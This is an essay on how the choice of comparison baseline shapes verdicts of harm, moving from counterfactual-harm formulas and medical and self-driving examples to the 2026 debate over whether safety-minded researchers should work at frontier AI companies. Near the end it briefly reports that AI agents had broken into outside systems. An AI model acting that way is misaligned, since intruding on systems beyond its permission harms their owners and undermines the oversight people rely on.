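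Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, agrees with most of Bender and colleagues' paper but thinks it is wrong to focus on model size. He argues that small models can also be racist and opaque, so these dangers give us no reason to prefer them. This is a good comparative objection, but Goldberg goes too far when he says that none of the paper's concerns is about size. Bender and colleagues cite an experiment in which larger models reproduced personal information from their training data more readily than smaller ones.

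Goldberg also sees a drawback in one of the paper's alternatives, as he understands it. He argues that a model trained without any slurs couldn't recognise abuse, so it would be useless for filtering out toxic text. The next day he conceded that the authors might have been describing risks for users to consider rather than prescribing how models must behave. Two days after that, a reader replied that the authors had never proposed such a model.

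His other complaint was that the paper took a one-sided political view without admitting it. Another reader, jvasilakes, answered that nobody makes this complaint about papers that assume bigger models are better. Bender and colleagues offer some evidence for this asymmetry by citing a survey of papers from three leading AI conferences in 2018 and 2019. Most of the sampled papers offered improved accuracy alone as their main contribution, and none offered improved efficiency.

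## Better than what? How the choice of comparison decides the verdict

Suppose a company's hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants (the figures are invented). The recruiters it replaced rejected 15%, and a version that costs twice as much would reject 6%. The company compares the tool with its recruiters and calls it an improvement. A critic compares it with the more expensive version and says the company is turning people away to save money. Both compare the tool with a real alternative, as Demsetz wanted, and they agree on the figures. But they chose different baselines, and they may also disagree about whether the more expensive version is feasible.

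### Harmed compared with what?

People often need a baseline even to say that someone has been harmed. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, the most widely accepted definition, an act harms someone overall if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this definition into a formula that an AI system could use to make decisions. But "without it" is ambiguous, because the person who acted could have done something else instead or nothing at all. They therefore measure harm against a default action, which the person asking the question has to choose. The natural default is a placebo when judging a drug, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor.

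Their medical examples show why one default doesn't work for every case. A disease kills half of the patients who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Suppose a doctor who should have given Treatment 1 gives nothing, and the patient dies. There was a 60% chance that the treatment would have saved her, so the doctor's neglect counts as harmful. If a passing stranger with no duty to treat her also gives her nothing and she dies, the default is to give nothing, so the stranger hasn't harmed her, though he may deserve blame for not helping.

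Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. The two treatments have the same survival rate, since half of the 40% whom Treatment 1 doesn't cure survive anyway. But some of the people who die from Treatment 2 would have lived with no treatment.

| Default action | Patients whom Treatment 1 harms | Patients whom Treatment 2 harms |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
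| Treatment 2 | 16% | 0% |

Richens and colleagues calculate the first row. The other two follow from their formula if the treatments' effects on a patient are independent. They also propose that a harm-averse decision-maker should subtract a penalty for harm. With no treatment as the default, the penalty favours Treatment 1, which doctors prefer. But if a hospital already uses Treatment 2 and takes that as its default, the same penalty favours Treatment 2. Someone who is especially averse to harm and measures it from the status quo will tend to keep the status quo.

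Richens and colleagues would probably reject that use of their formula. In another of their examples, a doctor follows the guidelines by giving Treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. They still compare this with giving no treatment. But they base that choice on how people would ordinarily understand the question, and they give no general method for choosing a default. They consider the freedom to choose an advantage. We can't tell someone whether a treatment is effective until we know what she is comparing it with.

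Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object to comparing each treatment separately with no treatment. When they compare all three options at once, Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. Treatment 1 now does harm because 20% of its patients die and Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of them.

This complicates Askell's argument slightly, because "the system does some harm" may already contain a comparison. If human recruiters would also have rejected an applicant, the hiring tool didn't harm her compared with them, though it may have harmed her compared with a fairer tool. But some philosophers count pain, disease and death as harms whatever would have happened otherwise, and on that view the stitches in Askell's example harm a patient even if the operation saves her life. The counterfactual account implies only that the operation didn't harm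 her overall.

### The car with two options

The list of options can matter as much as the default. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern imagine a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and will hit it in 8 seconds. The self-driving car could alert its driver, Bob, but the manufacturer assumes drivers need 10 seconds to react, so it has programmed the car to choose between doing nothing and steering into the safety fence. The car hits the fence and injures Bob. They score this outcome 0.5, a collision with the stationary car 0, and no injury 1.

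On the simple counterfactual account, the manufacturer has a complete defence, because Bob would have been worse off if the car had done nothing. Beckers and colleagues disagree. On their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default level of well-being, and also worse than what an alternative would have led to while certain facts stay as they were. If the default is no injury, and we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car never hit the stationary one, then he would have been unhurt without the fence, so steering into it harmed him. They call it *strict* harm only if the alternative would really have been at least as good for him. Doing nothing would really have led to a worse crash, so the manufacturer can say that it harmed Bob but was justified.

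Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again.

| Alternative to hitting the fence | Score for Bob | Verdict on hitting the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing and hit the stationary car | 0 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Alert Bob, if he drives as well as he says | 1 | Strict harm |

The crash and Bob's injuries are the same in both rows. Beckers and colleagues try only to locate the disagreement precisely, not to settle who is right.

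Part of it is about the facts. If Bob would have avoided injury with probability *q* and otherwise hit the stationary car, alerting him was worth *q* on average, which is better than the fence when *q* is above one half. (This leaves out the risk to oncoming drivers.) Part of it is also about which options belong on the list. The manufacturer excluded the alert when it designed the car. At that stage it also had options that neither row contains, such as better sensors or a longer following distance, which are no longer available eight seconds before a crash. A company can therefore truthfully say that it chose the best option available, even though it had reduced the options to two itself.

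Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about AI in medicine. A system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. Her family compares the system's decision with the diagnosis a doctor would probably have made. The hospital compares policies and says that using the system was the best one. The Swedish mammography trial also compares policies, so it can't show what would have happened to one particular woman. The hospital may be right to keep using the system, and the family may also be right that it harmed the patient.

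### Three treatments in a circle

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that comparing every option with every other to avoid choosing a baseline can go badly wrong. They invent three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, an infection that isn't yet making the patient ill. They rank six outcomes from worst to best: death within a year, tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, tuberculosis that resists weak ones, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

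| Option | What happens to patients |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

A doctor compares two treatment options by asking how many patients would do better on each. Nobody can observe the same patient on both, so trials only narrow the answer to a range. Between one half and two-thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and the same range applies to weak antibiotics over strong ones. So the doctor switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics, so the two switches have left most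 patients worse off, even though each seemed to help at least as many patients as it harmed.

The circle arises because the doctor counts how many people gain but ignores how much they gain. Saving a patient from death and sparing a cured patient some nausea each count as one gain. A software company that approves each update because more users gain than lose could end up in the same circle.

Sawant and Stensrud's remedy is to give every outcome a score and compare the options' average scores. Because each option then has a single number, the ranking can't be circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The baseline also stops mattering, because an option's average is the same whatever we compare it with, but somebody still has to choose the scores.

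| Option | Scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Scores 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | Scores 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

All three sets of scores rank the outcomes in the same order, from death to a cure without side effects. The middle set scores any cure much higher than latent tuberculosis, which puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last. The set on the right scores latent tuberculosis nearly as high as a cure, which reverses the order. Sawant and Stensrud note that suitable scores can produce any order. The example shows that two people who agree about every trial and about how to rank the outcomes can still recommend opposite treatments. Sawant and Stensrud built it to make the circle as clear as possible, so it isn't evidence that real treatments often behave like this.

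### The dispute over frontier companies

The largest current argument of this kind is about whether anyone who takes the dangers of AI seriously should be building the most powerful models. Anthropic gives its reasons for doing so in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a 20,000-word document that it uses to train Claude, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026). Askell wrote most of the constitution, though not necessarily the passage on this question. Anthropic admits there that it is developing a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the field to others.

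Anthropic's argument compares staying in AI development with stopping alone while its rivals continue. It applies if powerful AI is coming regardless of what Anthropic does. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) paraphrases this condition as "if powerful AI is inevitable", which is a stronger claim, because governments might be able to prevent powerful AI even if Anthropic can't. The argument needs only the weaker claim to show that staying is better than stopping alone. It would need something closer to Axios' version to show that staying is the best thing anyone could bring about.

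Critics have responded with other comparisons, or with none. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

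The statement names no baseline, so it doesn't meet the demanding norm as a case for stopping Anthropic. It would have been hard for the signatories to agree on one. They include the founder of PauseAI, a campaign to pause AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, whom Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, identifies with the movement to accelerate it. These two would probably ask for opposite things. But some of the statement's complaints do imply an alternative. A company that markets itself as safer than it is could stop doing so immediately, and it could keep a pledge without its rivals' cooperation.

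"Not safe" is also a judgement against a standard, and a company can fail that standard while beating everyone else. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, graded nine AI companies on safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The institute's chair and its president both signed the statement in November, which is consistent with the index because a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment", as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

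We need a ranking to choose among the nine companies. The standard helps us decide how hard to look for other options, because if the best one on the list gets a C+, the search is worth a lot of effort. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that the most important question is whether Anthropic's approach will work, and that "only sometimes do you get to respond, 'compared to what alternative?'"

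In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to his fellow researchers, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of deep learning, rejects the arguments that America must build self-improving AI before China does and that each company must build it before its less moral competitors. He says that neither country and no company is ready to build it safely. He wants development to slow down, and writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." In the car example, his default is no injury, so hitting the fence is not good enough even if it is better than hitting the other car.

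Bengio's baseline for the industry is a general slowdown, but one researcher can't bring that about by resigning. She can do other work, and Bengio suggests nonprofits such as his own organisation, LawZero, to which he says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes another choice, a job at METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. Bengio concedes that staying has real advantages, because employees have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he doesn't compare what one researcher could achieve by staying with what she could achieve at LawZero, and he has an obvious interest in recruiting her. The answer may well differ between researchers who study safety and those who make models more capable.

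Verdicts on AI regulation also depend on the comparison. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the two joined the call in October 2026. Mowshowitz judged a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. Someone who assumed that the alternative was no regulation at all, rather than the existing state laws, would have rated the bill more highly.

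### When somebody else would do worse

Anthropic's reasoning has the same form as a puzzle that Richens and colleagues discuss. Bob has $2. A thief, Alice, steals $1, which prevents another thief, Eve, from stealing both dollars. Bob ends up $1 richer than he would have been without Alice, so on the simple counterfactual account she hasn't harmed him, though most people think she has. In a second story, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. Here it seems right to take into account what Eve would have done.

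The two stories have identical causal structures, but Richens and colleagues ask a different question about each, and the formula doesn't determine which question to ask. For the theft, they hold Eve's behaviour fixed and measure what Alice directly did to Bob, which was to take $1. For the shooting, they include Eve's response, because Alice shot only to prevent the torture.

We should count what Anthropic's rivals would do if Anthropic is like Alice with the gun, but if it is like Alice the thief, "somebody worse would have done it" is a poor excuse. The signatories complain that Anthropic uses safety to court investors, which amounts to calling it the thief. Its share sale raised more than $81 billion, so it clearly gains from the bet, and its reasoning should be checked carefully, like any self-serving argument. But people can have mixed motives, and Anthropic's motives don't affect how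 likely a catastrophe is.

Anthropic also differs importantly from either Alice, because her act stops Eve, while Anthropic's presence at the frontier doesn't stop its rivals from building dangerous models. Any benefit therefore has to come from influencing them, for instance through its research or the example it sets. Its presence might also push them to go faster. Benton writes that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and Anthropic is part of that competition.

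### Who decides what is feasible?

Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic stays in the race, 12% if it leaves alone, and 4% if all the companies slow down together. Then Anthropic is right that staying is better than leaving alone, and Bengio is right that the race is much worse than a slowdown. They disagree about policy only if they disagree about whether the slowdown is feasible. (If Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals enough, the 12% might really be 9%, and the bet would fail even on its own baseline.)

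Whether an alternative is feasible depends largely on who would have to take it. Anthropic can't bring about a joint slowdown alone, because it doesn't control its rivals, but the companies together, or governments, might be able to. Suppose that each company would slow down if the others did, but would race if they raced. Then each can truthfully say that it has no better option than racing, and the race continues because they all reason this way. Bengio quotes a similar account from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon said his colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and decided that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

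A company's view of what is feasible deserves some weight, because it knows its rivals and its own finances. But a company that lobbies on AI laws helps determine which laws are possible, so it can't treat the absence of a good law as fixed, any more than the car manufacturer can treat the missing alert as fixed. Critics can make the opposite mistake and assume that whatever they want is feasible. Bengio himself recalls that the United States proposed international control of atomic weapons in 1946, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

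Criticism can also change what is feasible. If companies would slow down only when enough voters or employees pushed for it, then people who push for it are helping to create the alternative that the demanding norm requires them to identify. Bengio doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time, yet he signed the letter calling for a regulator. His position is consistent because an unlikely option can be worth asking for, and asking may make it more likely.

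In the invented figures, a joint slowdown would lower the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, and driving out Anthropic alone would raise it by 2. So a campaign reduces the risk on average if its chance of producing a joint slowdown is more than a third of its chance of driving out Anthropic alone. This gives critics a reason to aim at the whole industry, or at governments, unless they think one company's exit would lead the others to follow.

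There is some evidence that criticism has this effect. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported that month, in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, that public attention to AI risk had surged after Coxon's resignation and that the heads of frontier companies had called for a slowdown. We can't tell how much Coxon contributed, because AI agents had recently broken into outside systems, which would have alarmed people anyway. And a chief executive risks little by calling for a slowdown that begins when everyone else agrees. Bengio heard Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic address the UN Security Council later in September, and thought their speeches were very similar to his own but their actions were nothing like their speeches. Still, Anthropic published its bet in January, before any of this happened. If its competitors now say that they want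 to slow down, it should compare staying in the race with a joint slowdown as well as with leaving by itself.
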